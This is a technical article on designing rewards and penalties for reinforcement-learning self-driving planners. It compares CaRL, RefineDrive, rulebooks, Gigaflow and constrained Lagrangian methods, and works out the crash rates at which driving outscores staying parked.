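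### How a weighted sum can reward standing still

Sums are common in training because they give feedback at every step. One example is the reward that Jaeger and colleagues wrote to reproduce a CARLA planner called Think2Drive. It adds a speed term to the distance travelled in metres, and subtracts penalties for straying from the route and for steering. The speed term is

1 − |v − target speed| / 7.5

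with speeds in metres per second. On a clear road with a 30 km/h limit, the target is 80 percent of the limit, or 6.7 metres per second. A car that drives at this speed collects 1 for its speed and 0.67 for its distance in each 0.1-second step. A parked car still collects 0.11 per step, and as long as it is on its route it pays no penalty for position.

Driving earns 15 times as much as staying parked, so a skilled policy scores higher by moving. An unskilled policy drifts off its route or hits something, and this reward subtracts 1 point plus the car's speed in metres per second for a collision. Early in training, staying parked can therefore score higher than any driving the policy can manage. This is called a local optimum, meaning that every small change to the policy lowers the score even though a much better policy exists.

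### CaRL: one source of reward

Jaeger and colleagues designed the CaRL reward to avoid such traps. Progress is the only thing that earns points:

r = RC × ∏p − T

RC is the percentage of the route completed during the step, so a whole route is worth 100 points. Each p is a soft penalty, a factor between 0 and 1. T is a deduction at the end of the rollout.

Six events end the rollout in CARLA: a collision, leaving the road, running a red light, running a stop sign, straying more than 30 metres from the route, and standing still for more than 90 seconds. The penalty T is 1 for collisions and red lights and 0 for the rest. Jaeger and colleagues kept the penalty small so that a policy early in training would not lose points by starting to drive.

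The soft penalties cover rules that a driver may have to break to avoid a crash:

| Condition | Factor p |
|---|---|
| On the pavement or in an oncoming lane | 0 |
| Away from the lane centre | Falls from 1 at the centre to 0 at the lane marking |
| Speeding | Falls from 1 at the limit to 0 at 8 km/h above it |
| Would hit something within 1 second at constant speed | 0.5 |
| Harsh motion | Falls by one twelfth for each of six limits exceeded |

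The factors multiply, so a car that is 4 km/h too fast and halfway between the lane centre and the marking keeps only a quarter of its progress. Once one factor reaches zero, the others have no effect, so a car in the oncoming lane loses nothing more by speeding.

Multiplying progress by penalty factors also has the weakness that a stationary car earns no reward, so the factors have nothing to reduce. If the factor for harsh motion applied only at the moment of the violation, a car that had just jerked to a halt would not be penalized. In CARLA, the penalties for near-misses and harsh motion therefore last for 500 steps, or 50 seconds.

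A crash ends the episode, so the car loses the reward for any further progress, and the discount factor determines how much that loss deters the policy from crashing. The trained policy averaged 16.4 km/h, and the training routes were 1 km long. With a discount factor of 0.99 per 0.1-second step, a car at that speed can expect about 4.6 more points, so it loses 5.6 by crashing, including T. Suppose it can cross a junction now or wait three seconds for a gap that is certain to be safe. Waiting reduces the 4.6 points to 3.4. On these terms alone, crossing now has the higher expected return unless the risk of a crash is above about 21 percent.

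### The comparison with the Roach reward

Roach is an earlier CARLA planner, also trained with PPO. Its reward adds terms for how closely the car matches a desired speed, position and orientation, which hand-written rules calculate at every step. This gives the learner constant guidance, but it also rewards the car for following the rules when they are wrong, and it left room for loopholes such as waiting at green lights.

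Jaeger and colleagues trained policies with each reward in CARLA, using five training runs per setting, and tested them on routes of 1 to 2 km. They varied the mini-batch size, which is the number of driving steps PPO averages over for each policy update. The table gives the mean driving score out of 100 and the standard deviation across runs.

| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
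|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

With small batches, the denser reward worked better, as earlier research would suggest, but with large batches it failed almost completely. On many routes the policy stayed still, which earned high rewards for position and orientation. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that averaging over more steps smooths out the random variation that would otherwise move the policy out of a local optimum. The CaRL reward gives nothing for standing still, so it doesn't have this local optimum.

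They offer this as a hypothesis, but the results could have another explanation. Every setting used the same amount of driving, so the policy was changed only a quarter as many times with the larger batches. By the end, the policy with the Roach reward had begun to accelerate but had not learned to steer, so it may have still been learning, only slowly. The gap between the two rewards' best results, 38 and 34, is also smaller than the variation between runs with the Roach reward. The table is good evidence that the two rewards respond differently to batch size, but weak evidence that the simpler one is better at its best setting.

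Large batches matter because they let many simulators run in parallel. Jaeger and colleagues then trained a policy for 300 million steps with a mini-batch of 16,384, which took a week on eight graphics processors. It reached a driving score of 64, compared with 31 for a similar policy trained on 10 million steps. Roach in its original configuration scored 22 and Think2Drive scored 7, but both learned from far less driving. Nobody tried the Roach reward at the larger scale.

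A rule-based planner, PDM-Lite, still scored higher, at 73. It completed every route, while CaRL completed 82 percent on average, and it hit other vehicles half as often, but CaRL drove 31 percent faster. PDM-Lite also reads from the simulator which scenario is coming and applies a special rule for it, which gives it an advantage.

### What changed on nuPlan

nuPlan needed a different version of the reward. Its rollouts always last 15 seconds, so a car that completes its route early has no more progress to lose. Policies trained on progress alone drove aggressively and paid less attention to collisions. Jaeger and colleagues therefore gave 60 of the 100 available points for surviving, spread evenly over the 150 steps, and 40 for progress. The resulting policy scored 91.3 in replayed traffic and 90.6 in reactive traffic, against 92.8 and 92.1 for the rule-based PDM-Closed.

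They then tried a weighted sum, adding the terms for time to collision, speed and comfort with the weights of nuPlan's own score instead of multiplying progress by them. The policy trained with this reward scored 93.9 and 93.1, beating PDM-Closed in both kinds of traffic. It also trained on twice as many steps, so the new reward may not account for the whole gain.

In preliminary tests in CARLA, the same change made driving worse, because a parked car gets full marks for speed, comfort and time to collision. It is harder for a policy to learn to stay parked on nuPlan, because each rollout starts at the human driver's speed and replayed traffic may hit a car that stops. Jaeger and colleagues recommend the sum only to people who want the highest possible nuPlan score.

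The CaRL paper states several limits. The policies used exact simulator data instead of camera images, trained on the towns where they were tested, and met only seven types of dangerous scenario at speeds up to 80 km/h. They have not been used in a real car. CaRL often misses motorway exits, and cars that run red lights hit it from behind. The comfort limits in CARLA are very loose, allowing braking of 20 metres per second squared, about five times nuPlan's limit. PPO adds up rewards over many steps, which may suit a reward that gives so little guidance. Learning methods that rely more on step-by-step estimates might struggle with it.

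### RefineDrive: progress only after safety

Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *RefineDrive*, use a layered reward to train a planner on NAVSIM with GRPO. They call a path hard-safe if it has full marks for collisions, drivable area and time to collision. F is 1 for a hard-safe path and 0 for any other, P is progress, and S is a safety score between 0 and 1. The reward is

R = 2F + (1 − 0.5F)·S + 0.25·F·P

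An unsafe path scores only S, which is at most 1. A hard-safe path scores between 2 and 2.75, so no amount of progress can raise an unsafe path above a hard-safe one.

S breaks ties between unsafe paths. For each of three hazards (obstacles, short time to collision and the road edge), it combines the smallest margin along the path with the time of the first violation. A path that clips the kerb after three seconds therefore scores higher than one that goes straight off the road.

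Suppose the four paths from the earlier example have safety scores of 0.8 for careful driving, 0.5 for the near-miss, 0.9 for standing still and 0.2 for the crash. Their rewards are 2.63, 0.50, 2.45 and 0.20. GRPO then compares each with the group's average:

| Path | Advantage with PDMS | Advantage with the layered reward |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | +1.25 | +1.07 |
| Fast, with a near-miss | +0.15 | −0.86 |
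| Standing still | +0.15 | +0.91 |
| Crash | −1.55 | −1.13 |

With PDMS, the policy becomes slightly more likely to repeat the near-miss, because the crash lowers the group's average. The layered reward strongly discourages the near-miss, but it encourages standing still almost as much as careful driving. The difference becomes clear only in groups where every path is safe, because GRPO's division by the standard deviation then magnifies the small reward for progress. In tight traffic, a stationary car with wide margins can even outscore a moving one with narrow margins, because the safety score contributes up to 0.5 for a hard-safe path and progress only 0.25.

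On average this did not happen. Sun and colleagues first trained the planner to imitate human drivers, then added a correction stage. They collected the planner's crashes and road departures, found a similar human path that would have been safe in each scene, and trained the planner to produce that path along with a description of what went wrong. Starting from this planner, they compared the layered reward with PDMS itself. All figures are averages out of 100.

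| Training | Collisions | Drivable area | Time to collision | Progress | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 98.6 | 95.8 | 95.4 | 81.1 | 87.7 |
| Imitation and correction | 98.7 | 96.4 | 95.9 | 82.0 | 88.6 |
| Then PDMS as the reward | 98.2 | 97.8 | 94.9 | 87.2 | 91.1 |
| Then the layered reward | 98.7 | 98.2 | 95.9 | 87.2 | 91.7 |
| Layered reward without the correction stage | 97.8 | 97.7 | 94.1 | 88.8 | 91.2 |

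Training on PDMS raised progress by 5.2 points but made collisions and near-misses more common. Training on the layered reward achieved the same progress without making them more common. The two methods differ by only 0.6 points in total PDMS, so the total alone hides most of the improvement in safety.

The last row weakens the case for using the reward on its own. Without the correction stage, the layered reward also made collisions and near-misses more common than they were after imitation. Ranking every safe path above every unsafe one during training does not guarantee safer driving in new scenes, where the planner relies only on camera images and its own past motion. Sun and colleagues also don't report how much results vary between training runs, and some of these differences are half a point or less.

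Like PDMS, this reward has no term for driving direction. The planner scored 98.1 on the driving-direction test, lower than all but one of the six planners in the comparison.

### A product with penalties subtracted

Selim, Cipriani and Johansson (2026), in *Beyond Policy Support*, combine three of the methods in one reward. Their policy learns entirely from nuPlan recordings, without driving in a simulator during training. It plans 3.2 seconds at a time, in 32 steps, and each step earns

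r = p × ∏f − c(area) − c(TTC)

where p is progress relative to the speed limit. The six factors f cover the drivable area, lane position, direction, speed, time to collision and comfort. The last two terms are deductions for coming close to a serious violation, such as a time to collision under 0.95 seconds. If the car hits something or strays more than half a metre off the drivable area at any point, the whole 3.2 seconds are worth −5, and the car gets no credit for what might have followed.

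When a car is barely moving, p is close to zero, so multiplying it by the factors hardly changes the score. The subtracted terms still apply, so a car creeping towards a pedestrian loses points, as it would under a weighted sum.

Selim and colleagues keep the comfort factor at 0.5 or above and every other factor at 0.1 or above, so that bad driving reduces the reward for progress without making it negative. Because the factors multiply, the reward can still become very small despite these minimums. Two factors at 0.1 leave 1 percent of the reward for progress, and three leave 0.1 percent.

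The complete method scored 91.3 on nuPlan in replayed traffic and 84.3 in reactive traffic. The same network trained only to imitate human drivers scored 89.8 and 82.4. Ordinary reinforcement learning from the recordings scored 89.4 and 83.4, so most of the gain came from the part of the method that steers the policy away from manoeuvres that don't fit how the surrounding traffic behaved in the recordings. Selim and colleagues did not test other rewards, so their results don't show whether the subtracted penalties help.

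### Strict priority and rulebooks

A strict order of priority goes further than layers by removing weights entirely. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) proposed one in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. Each rule in a rulebook scores how badly a drive violates it, and the designer ranks the rules by importance. Drive A is at least as good as drive B if, for every rule that A violates more than B does, A violates some higher-ranked rule less.

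Suppose a broken-down truck blocks the lane, and the rules, from highest to lowest priority, are to avoid collisions, keep a safe distance, stay in the lane and make progress. Squeezing past inside the lane breaks the safe-distance rule. Crossing the line to pass breaks only the lane rule, so it ranks higher. Waiting behind the truck sacrifices only progress, so it ranks highest, and the car waits until the truck moves. To get the car past, the designer has to rank progress above lane keeping or add a rule against blocking the road.

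The ranking doesn't have to be complete. A designer who cannot say whether damaging a parked car is worse than mounting an empty pavement can leave the two rules unranked, and the rulebook then does not rank some pairs of drives. A weighted sum would force a choice, perhaps one that nobody had thought about.

A rulebook that puts avoiding collisions first, avoiding near-misses second and making progress third ranks careful driving best of the four paths, followed by standing still, the near-miss and the crash. RefineDrive's reward gives the same order.

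Strict priority becomes awkward when violations vary in degree. If clearance outranks progress, a path that passes a parked car at 1.52 metres ranks above one that passes at 1.51 metres, even if the wider path takes twice as long. The designer can prevent this by counting only clearances below some threshold as violations.

Uncertainty causes a harder problem. If the planner compares paths by their probability of a collision, pulling out at a junction might carry a risk of one in a million, while waiting carries none. Under strict priority, no amount of progress can outweigh even that small difference in collision risk, so the car never pulls out. Treating every risk below some level as zero solves this, but the designer then has to decide how much risk to accept in return for progress, which is the trade-off that strict priority was meant to avoid.

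PPO and GRPO also need a numeric reward, but a rulebook gives only an order of priority. If each pass-or-fail rule is scored 0 or 1, a weighted sum can reproduce a complete ranking of the rules, provided each weight is larger than the sum of all lower weights. Three rules could have weights of 4, 2 and 1. With ten rules, the same doubling gives a top weight of 512. If the training drives then include a serious violation, the policy gets hardly any signal from the lowest rules, even if it has already learned to obey the highest ones.

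## Setting how much each violation costs

A collision penalty of 10 or 100 is meaningful only relative to the reward the car gets for driving. Their ratio determines how often a car can crash and still outscore one that stays parked.

### From a penalty to a crash rate

Suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometre on a 10 km trip, and a crash subtracts 100 points and ends the trip. A completed trip scores 10, a trip that ends in a crash halfway scores 5 − 100 = −95, and a parked car scores 0. The car breaks even if it completes 9.5 trips for every crash, which is 95 km on completed trips plus 5 km on the failed one. Driving therefore scores higher than staying parked if the car crashes less than once per 100 km.

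The length of the trip and the place of the crash make no difference. If the car earns g points per kilometre and loses C points per crash, then D kilometres with N crashes return gD − CN. This is above zero when D/N is greater than C/g, so

break-even distance = C / g

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) cites figures showing that human drivers in the United States average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. If a simulated car earns 1 point per kilometre, the crash penalty would have to be 829,000 points for any car that crashes more often than that to score higher by staying parked. With a penalty of 100 points, a car that crashes 8,000 times as often as human drivers would still score higher by driving. The same paper gives one crash per 24,800 km for San Francisco, so the target crash rate depends heavily on which roads and which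 crashes the designer has in mind.

Most rewards also contain arrival bonuses or time penalties. Knox and colleagues handle these by comparing the returns of three drives: one that arrives, one that crashes halfway and one that never starts. At the break-even point,

completed trips per crash = (parked − crash) / (completed − parked)

Adding half a trip for the crash itself and multiplying by the trip length gives the break-even distance. In the example, a 10-point bonus for arriving cuts this distance from 100 km to 52.5 km. Without the bonus, subtracting 10 points from a parked car when time runs out cuts it to 47.5 km. Either change roughly halves the level of safety needed to break even.

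The penalty also determines how much crash risk is worth taking for extra progress once the car is moving. A bold merge that gains 100 metres before the rollout ends adds 0.1 points. With a penalty of 100, the merge raises the expected score if it adds less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of a crash. With a penalty of 829,000, the limit is about 1 in 8 million.

### The same arithmetic for a gated score

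An at-fault collision with another road user sets PDMS to zero, so the penalty is the score the rollout would otherwise have received, which is at most 1 point.

A smooth path with no near-miss and 0.9 of the attainable progress scores 0.958, and one with full progress scores 1. If the faster path has a probability q of a collision, its expected score is 1 − q. The two paths have equal expected scores when q is 0.042, so raising progress from 0.9 to 1.0 offsets a collision in about one rollout in 24. Each rollout lasts four seconds, so that is one collision per 96 seconds of driving. Compared with standing still on a clear road, full progress offsets a collision in 5 rollouts out of 12.

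This weighting of progress against collisions helps explain how DriveSTA outscored the human drivers on NAVSIM while crashing more often. Its average progress was 5.4 percentage points higher, enough to offset the penalty for a collision in one of every 44 rollouts.

To fix this, a designer has to give collisions a negative score or give progress a much smaller weight. The gate cannot be stricter, because it already multiplies by zero. If the car covers 40 metres in each rollout, a collision would have to score about −860,000 for the gain from 0.9 to 1.0 to offset only one collision per 829,000 km.

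### What the 2021 survey found

In 2021, Knox and colleagues applied the three-drive test to published rewards. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they could find from leading robotics and machine-learning venues. In 13 of them, the reward included shaping, such as a bonus for overtaking or a penalty for turning the steering wheel. They studied ten papers in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers, and could run the test on nine.

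Seven of the nine rewards gave a higher return for crashing halfway than for staying parked. Chen and colleagues' reward, for example, adds the car's speed in metres per second at every 0.1-second step, so a car moving at 5 metres per second makes up the 10-point collision penalty in about 0.2 seconds. In the original CARLA reward, as the survey describes it, total collision damage subtracts 0.00002 points, which the car regains by advancing 0.02 millimetres.

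The remaining two rewards ranked the drives correctly but required very little safety. A reward by Isele and colleagues for crossing junctions breaks even at one crash per 0.11 km, and LeTS-Drive, the strictest of the nine, at one per 1.02 km. The survey estimated the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 by multiplying that age group's crash rate, the highest of any, by 37. Under LeTS-Drive's reward, a policy that crashed about 2,000 times as often as these drunk teenagers would still score better by driving than by not driving.

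These results measure how weak the penalties were, not how the trained cars drove. Under all nine rewards, a completed trip scored higher than a crash, which gave any policy that could avoid crashing an incentive to do so. One of the seven rewards that failed came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards do not apply. The figures also depend on assumed speeds, trip lengths and time limits, though no reasonable assumption would close a 2,000-fold gap. For example, LeTS-Drive's break-even distance would fall to 0.42 km if its time limit were twice as long, because a parked car would lose more points while waiting.

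### The eight checks

The survey derives eight checks from its criticisms. A designer can run most of them before training anything, but the fourth requires a trained policy. Failing any of the first four checks reveals a fault in the reward, while failing any of the others is a warning.

| Check | What to look for | What the survey found |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Reward for a way of driving rather than for its outcome, without a proof or argument that this is harmless | Shaping in 13 of 19 papers |
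| 2. Wrong preferences | A higher return for a drive that people agree is worse | 7 of 9 rewards |
| 3. Wrong risk tolerance | A break-even crash rate that people would not accept | All 9 rewards |
| 4. Learnable loopholes | Bad habits in the trained policy that raise its return | Racing cars that stayed in the middle of the track |
| 5. Missing attributes | An outcome that matters but has no term, such as passenger comfort | No count given |
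| 6. Redundant attributes | Two terms that measure the same outcome | No count given |
| 7. Trial-and-error design | Weights tuned until the trained policy drives acceptably | All 8 papers whose researchers described their process |
| 8. Incomplete description | No mention of the discount factor, step length or rules for ending a rollout | 9 of 10 papers |

Double counting can be hard to see when two penalties overlap only in part. A collision penalty and a penalty for repair costs both count damage to the ego vehicle, but the first also covers injuries and the second also covers ordinary wear. Deleting either one would leave out injuries or wear, so the designer has to separate the damage and count it once.

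Tuning the weights by trial and error is common, but Knox and colleagues argue that the resulting weights suit one learning algorithm after one length of training, and that their effect with other algorithms or training lengths is unknown. If researchers then use those weights to compare algorithms, the one used for tuning has an unfair advantage. Tuning is acceptable for a shaping term that the designer keeps separate from the true reward, or when watching the car changes the designer's mind about what good driving is.

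### Do newer rewards do better?

The same test applies to two recent rewards. CaRL, published in 2025, gives 100 points for a whole route and subtracts 1 for a collision. Rowe and colleagues (2026) adapted their reward from Gigaflow, the self-play simulator built by Cusumano-Towner and colleagues. In its setting for careful driving, the reward gives 1 point for reaching the goal and subtracts 3 for a collision, plus another 0.1 for each metre per second of speed. The calculation assumes a 200-metre trip at 10 metres per second, which fills the 20-second limit on a rollout.

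| Reward | Completed trip | Crash halfway | Parked | Break-even distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA (2017) | 1,003 | 501 | 0 | Crash beats parking |
| Isele and colleagues (2018) | 0.8 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.11 km |
| Chen and colleagues (2019) | 1,225 | 601.5 | −50 | Crash beats parking |
| LeTS-Drive (2019) | −31 | −2,342 | −120 | 1.02 km |
| CaRL (2025) | 100 | 49 | 0 | Crash beats parking |
| Rowe and colleagues (2026) | 1.05 | −3.98 | 0 | 0.9 km |

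The crash return for LeTS-Drive corrects a misprint in the survey, which gives −515.71 but calculates the break-even distance from the right value.

CaRL fails the second check, as most of the older rewards did, because its main deterrent to crashing is the loss of the remaining route. The newer self-play reward passes it but requires no more safety than LeTS-Drive did. This reward is given per goal rather than per kilometre, so its break-even distance grows with trip length. For a 1 km trip with a single goal, that distance is 3.6 km, far below any human record.

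A third reward, from *Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025), gives 25 points for arriving and subtracts 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. On these terms alone, a car that hit a pedestrian on five of every eight trips and arrived on the other three would score the same on average as one that stayed parked. The reward also gives points for speed and progress along the way, so driving could match staying parked at an even higher collision rate. However, the method also limits a separate measure of expected harm.

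### Scaling the penalty by severity

If the collision penalty grows with speed, a car that can no longer avoid a crash can still reduce its penalty by braking. With a fixed penalty, braking would make no difference. Two published formulas include speed. Gigaflow's penalty is α + 0.1v, where v is the car's speed in metres per second and α is a base between 0 and 3. LeTS-Drive's is 1,000 × (v² + 0.5).

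| Speed | Gigaflow, α = 3 | Gigaflow, α = 0 | LeTS-Drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 3.1 | 0.1 | 1,500 |
| 10 m/s | 4 | 1 | 100,500 |
| 20 m/s | 5 | 2 | 400,500 |

With the highest base penalty, a crash at 72 km/h gets only 1.6 times the penalty of one at walking pace, although the car has 400 times the kinetic energy. With no base penalty, the ratio is 20, but the penalty for a collision at walking pace is only a tenth of the reward for reaching a goal, so a car could increase its total reward by nudging others out of its way. LeTS-Drive's penalty grows with the square of the speed, as kinetic energy does, and includes a base that keeps the penalty for slow collisions high.

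Gigaflow's formula for the collision penalty uses the car's own speed, not the speed of impact. A car travelling at 10 metres per second therefore gets the same penalty for running into a wall, touching the bumper of a car moving at 9, or hitting a pedestrian.

Li and Okhrin estimate injury more directly, with a formula from earlier work on ethical path planning. It starts from the effective collision speed, which for road user A is

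Δv = closing speed × m_B / (m_A + m_B)

where m_A and m_B are the masses of the two road users. The estimated harm then rises along an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 as Δv increases. If a car weighing 1,500 kg hits a standing pedestrian weighing 75 kg at 10 metres per second, Δv is 9.5 for the pedestrian and 0.5 for the car. Between two cars of equal mass, it would be 5 for each.

The example also shows why it matters whose injuries the score counts. For comparison, Li and Okhrin define a "selfish" version that considers only the risk to the ego vehicle, and so would barely penalize hitting a pedestrian.

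The main version multiplies each person's harm by its probability to get a risk, then combines the average risk, the differences in risk between people, and the worst possible harm, however unlikely. The term for differences in risk can favor a change that helps no one. If two people face risks of 0.1 and 0.3, raising the smaller risk to 0.3 removes the difference, and only the rise in average risk counts against it. The calculation weights all road users equally, though the formula's use of mass already produces higher harm for pedestrians.

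Penalties for different violations must also be in proportion to one another. The reward in the same study subtracts 10 for hitting a vehicle, 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, and 15 for leaving the road. If a car can avoid the vehicle ahead only by driving onto an empty verge, it therefore scores higher by hitting the vehicle. If a pedestrian is in the way instead, both choices lose 15 points, and the separate harm measure determines which scores higher. The imbalance is worse in CIRL, which subtracts 100 once for hitting a pedestrian but 100 at every step for touching the pavement, so one second on an empty pavement is penalised as much as hitting ten people.

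### Money as a common unit

One way to make such comparisons consistent is to express every outcome in money. Knox and colleagues suggest a reward that measures the expected change in net profit across everyone a drive affects, including people outside the car. Some of these prices already exist. Government agencies use a "value of statistical life" to decide how much to spend on reducing small risks of death, and the US Department of Transportation set it at $11.6 million in 2020.

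Suppose a passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, so a manoeuvre that saves 10 seconds is worth about 5.6 cents. If the only danger is a $2,000 dent, the manoeuvre is worthwhile when the added risk is below 1 in 36,000. If the danger is a death, the limit is about 1 in 209 million, so a single collision penalty cannot represent both a dent and a death.

Other outcomes are harder to price. Breaking a traffic law can lead to a fine, but also to hours lost in court or time in prison, and it creates costs for the police. Even progress towards the destination is hard to price. A fixed reward per kilometre gives the same score to a service that always drops passengers halfway and one that cancels half its rides and completes the rest, because both cover half the trip on average, but most people would prefer the one that cancels.

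Expressing penalties in money is useful because it makes the trade-offs explicit, but it doesn't settle whether people accept them. The value of a statistical life describes what people will pay for slightly lower risks spread over a large population, but a pedestrian has not agreed to a higher risk so that a passenger can save time.

### When a large penalty keeps the car parked

A common argument against large penalties is that they teach the car not to move. A policy that has just begun training crashes constantly, so with a penalty of 829,000 points it scores best by staying still. It then gets no practice and never learns to drive well enough to score better by driving.

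Knox and colleagues reply that a designer can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well. If a planner trained to imitate people crashes once per 100 km and earns 1 point per kilometre, the crash penalty can be as high as 100 points before parking becomes the better choice. This helps, but the designer still can't reach a human-level penalty in one step.

They also suggest letting the penalty grow during training. The designer first sets the true penalty according to how much risk people would accept on real roads, then starts training with a much smaller one and raises it as the driving improves. For example, the designer could keep the penalty in points at half the number of kilometres the policy currently drives between crashes. Driving would then return half a point per kilometre, whatever the policy's skill. The smaller early penalty no longer affects which policy is best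 once the true penalty is in force.

The survey proposes this but did not test it. Qiu and colleagues raised their penalties less than threefold during training. A policy that begins by crashing every 100 metres would start with a penalty of 0.05, which would have to increase more than 16 million times to reach the human-level penalty of 829,000. At that level, one crash cancels the points from almost 83,000 ten-kilometre trips. A batch of training data would look excellent or disastrous depending on whether it happened to contain a crash, which makes it hard for a critic to learn the value of any state.

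### Gigaflow's random weights

Gigaflow trains with many penalties at once. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues fill each simulated town with up to 150 road users and control all of them with one neural network. At the start of each episode, every road user receives its own random reward weights. When controlling a road user, the network gets that road user's weights as an input, so it learns to drive under any combination of them. It does not get the other road users' weights.

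| Term | Weight during training | Careful setting |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal | +1 | +1 |
| Collision, before the speed term | 0 to 3 | 3 |
| Leaving the road | 0 to 3 | 3 |
| Running a red light | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Each comfort limit exceeded, per step | 0 to 0.1 | 0.05 |

With random weights, some cars drive cautiously, others run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic, so the policy has to handle all of them. The designer can also choose a driving style after training by changing the input weights, without training a new network. For example, lowering the red-light weight makes the car more likely to run red lights.

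The method may also reduce the risk of a policy that never moves, since drivers with low penalties keep exploring and all drivers share one network. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues did not test this separately. The method can't supply a human-level penalty, because the network was not trained with collision weights above 3.

Whether a red-light penalty deters a driver depends partly on how much value the driver loses to discounting while waiting. Gigaflow's discount factor is 0.999 per 0.3-second step. If a goal lies just beyond the junction, waiting 10 seconds reduces its value by about 0.03 points, and waiting a minute reduces it by 0.18. If red-light weights are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across drivers, about 3 percent of drivers would gain by running the shorter light and 18 percent by running the longer one, assuming no risk of a crash. The designers therefore kept red lights to 10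 seconds or less in training. They found that the policy still waited at the much longer lights it sometimes encountered in benchmarks.

Training covered 1.6 billion km of simulated driving in less than ten days on a machine with eight graphics processors. Much of that driving was uneventful, so the training method discarded the steps whose outcome the critic had predicted almost exactly, about 80 percent of the total. This more than doubled the training speed, and in smaller experiments the policy trained on all the steps drove worse.

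A single policy then beat the best earlier results on three benchmarks without training on data from any of them. It scored 93.8 on nuPlan with reactive traffic, against 92.2 for the best previous planner. On three sets of CARLA routes it scored 93, 99 and 92, against 90, 92 and 83 for the strongest rival in the same setup. In Waymax, a simulator based on recordings by the robotaxi company Waymo, it collided in 0.43 percent of scenes. Its designers examined all 187 of those collisions and judged five to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. In all these tests, the policy received object positions and maps rather than camera images.

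In a separate test with every driver on the careful setting, cars averaged more than 3 million km between incidents, over three times the distance between police-reported crashes in the United States. The conditions were favourable because all the drivers were copies of the same policy, made decisions 15 times a second, and saw vehicles as slightly larger than they were. On CARLA's Longest6 routes, where the other cars follow hand-written rules, the policy hit another vehicle about once every 12 km. Sisask and colleagues have since tried to reproduce this kind of training on their map of Tartu.

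At Gigaflow's careful setting, the reward for driving a few kilometres offsets the penalty for one crash. In its own traffic, Gigaflow drives about a million times farther than that between crashes, probably because a skilled driver can usually avoid a crash without giving up much progress, so even a small penalty is enough. When the designers tried 200 random sets of weights on nuPlan scenes, preferences about lane position, goals and comfort explained most of the variation in the paths, and the collision weight was not among the six most influential settings.

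The size of the penalty matters more when caution lowers the score and the danger is unlikely. Suppose a car on the careful setting approaches a blind corner at 10 metres per second, with its goal just beyond. Slowing down would delay the goal by 3 seconds and lose about 0.01 points, while hitting someone would lose 4 points plus the reward for the goal. Slowing down therefore raises the expected score only if the chance of a collision is above about 1 in 500. Gigaflow doesn't model hidden road users explicitly, so its incident-free distance is weak evidence of how the policy would take that corner.

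## Setting limits on violation rates in place of fixed penalties

A fixed penalty controls the crash rate only indirectly, because the rate also depends on how much reward the policy gains by taking risks. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer instead sets how often each violation may happen, and training adjusts the penalty to produce this rate. For example, a designer might let 1 percent of paths leave the road and train the policy to make as much progress as possible within that limit.

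### How the weights adjust

Let J be the policy's expected reward, Jₖ the rate at which it commits violation k, and dₖ the rate the designer permits. Training uses a combined objective called the Lagrangian:

L = J − Σ λₖ(Jₖ − dₖ)

Each λₖ is a Lagrange multiplier, which acts as the penalty weight for violation k. The policy changes to raise L, while the multipliers change to lower it. After each batch of driving, every multiplier moves in proportion to how far the measured rate is from the limit:

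λₖ ← max(0, λₖ + η(Jₖ − dₖ))

where η is a step size. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned price, which rises while the policy exceeds its budget and can fall once the policy drives cautiously enough.

Suppose the limit for leaving the road is 1 percent, the multiplier starts at 0.5 and η is 2.

| Batch | Paths that leave the road | Change in the multiplier | New multiplier |
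|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 2 × (0.21 − 0.01) = +0.40 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 11% | 2 × (0.11 − 0.01) = +0.20 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 0.5% | 2 × (0.005 − 0.01) = −0.01 | 1.09 |

The multiplier stops changing when the violation rate equals the limit, or when the multiplier falls to zero because the policy stays under the limit without a penalty. If the designer doubles the reward for progress, the multiplier can rise to compensate, whereas a fixed penalty would be half as large relative to that reward.

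With a strict limit, the multiplier rises much faster than it falls. Even if no path left the road again, undoing the first increase of 0.40 would take 20 batches. During that time, the policy may drive more cautiously than the designer asked. A smaller step size reduces the overshoot, but the policy then violates the limit for longer at the start.

Training can also oscillate between too many violations and too much caution. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this oscillation as a widely recognised problem even with a single multiplier. One remedy, taken from control engineering, is to adjust the multiplier according to the current violation rate and its trend, as well as the accumulated excess. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) also estimates the disturbances that push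 the violation rate off target.

### Constrained GRPO on NAVSIM

Girgis and colleagues combined these limits with GRPO. Their planner is Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters. They first trained it to imitate human driving, using 83 hours of recordings from Japan and then 92,000 NAVSIM scenes. For reinforcement learning, they used about 11,000 other scenes, going through them twice and sampling 16 paths per scene. Each run took almost 20 hours on eight graphics processors.

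They required 99 percent of paths to avoid at-fault collisions, 99 percent to stay on the drivable area and 99 percent to drive in the right direction. Within those limits, the planner maximised the weighted part of EPDMS, which covers progress, time to collision, comfort and lane keeping. They set no limit for red lights because the planner almost always obeyed them already.

The multipliers and the weight on the main reward always add up to 1. With three limits, all four weights might start at 0.25. If the drivable-area weight then rises to 0.70, the other three must sum to 0.30. One limit can therefore dominate training when necessary, but this reduces the combined weight on the main reward and the other limits.

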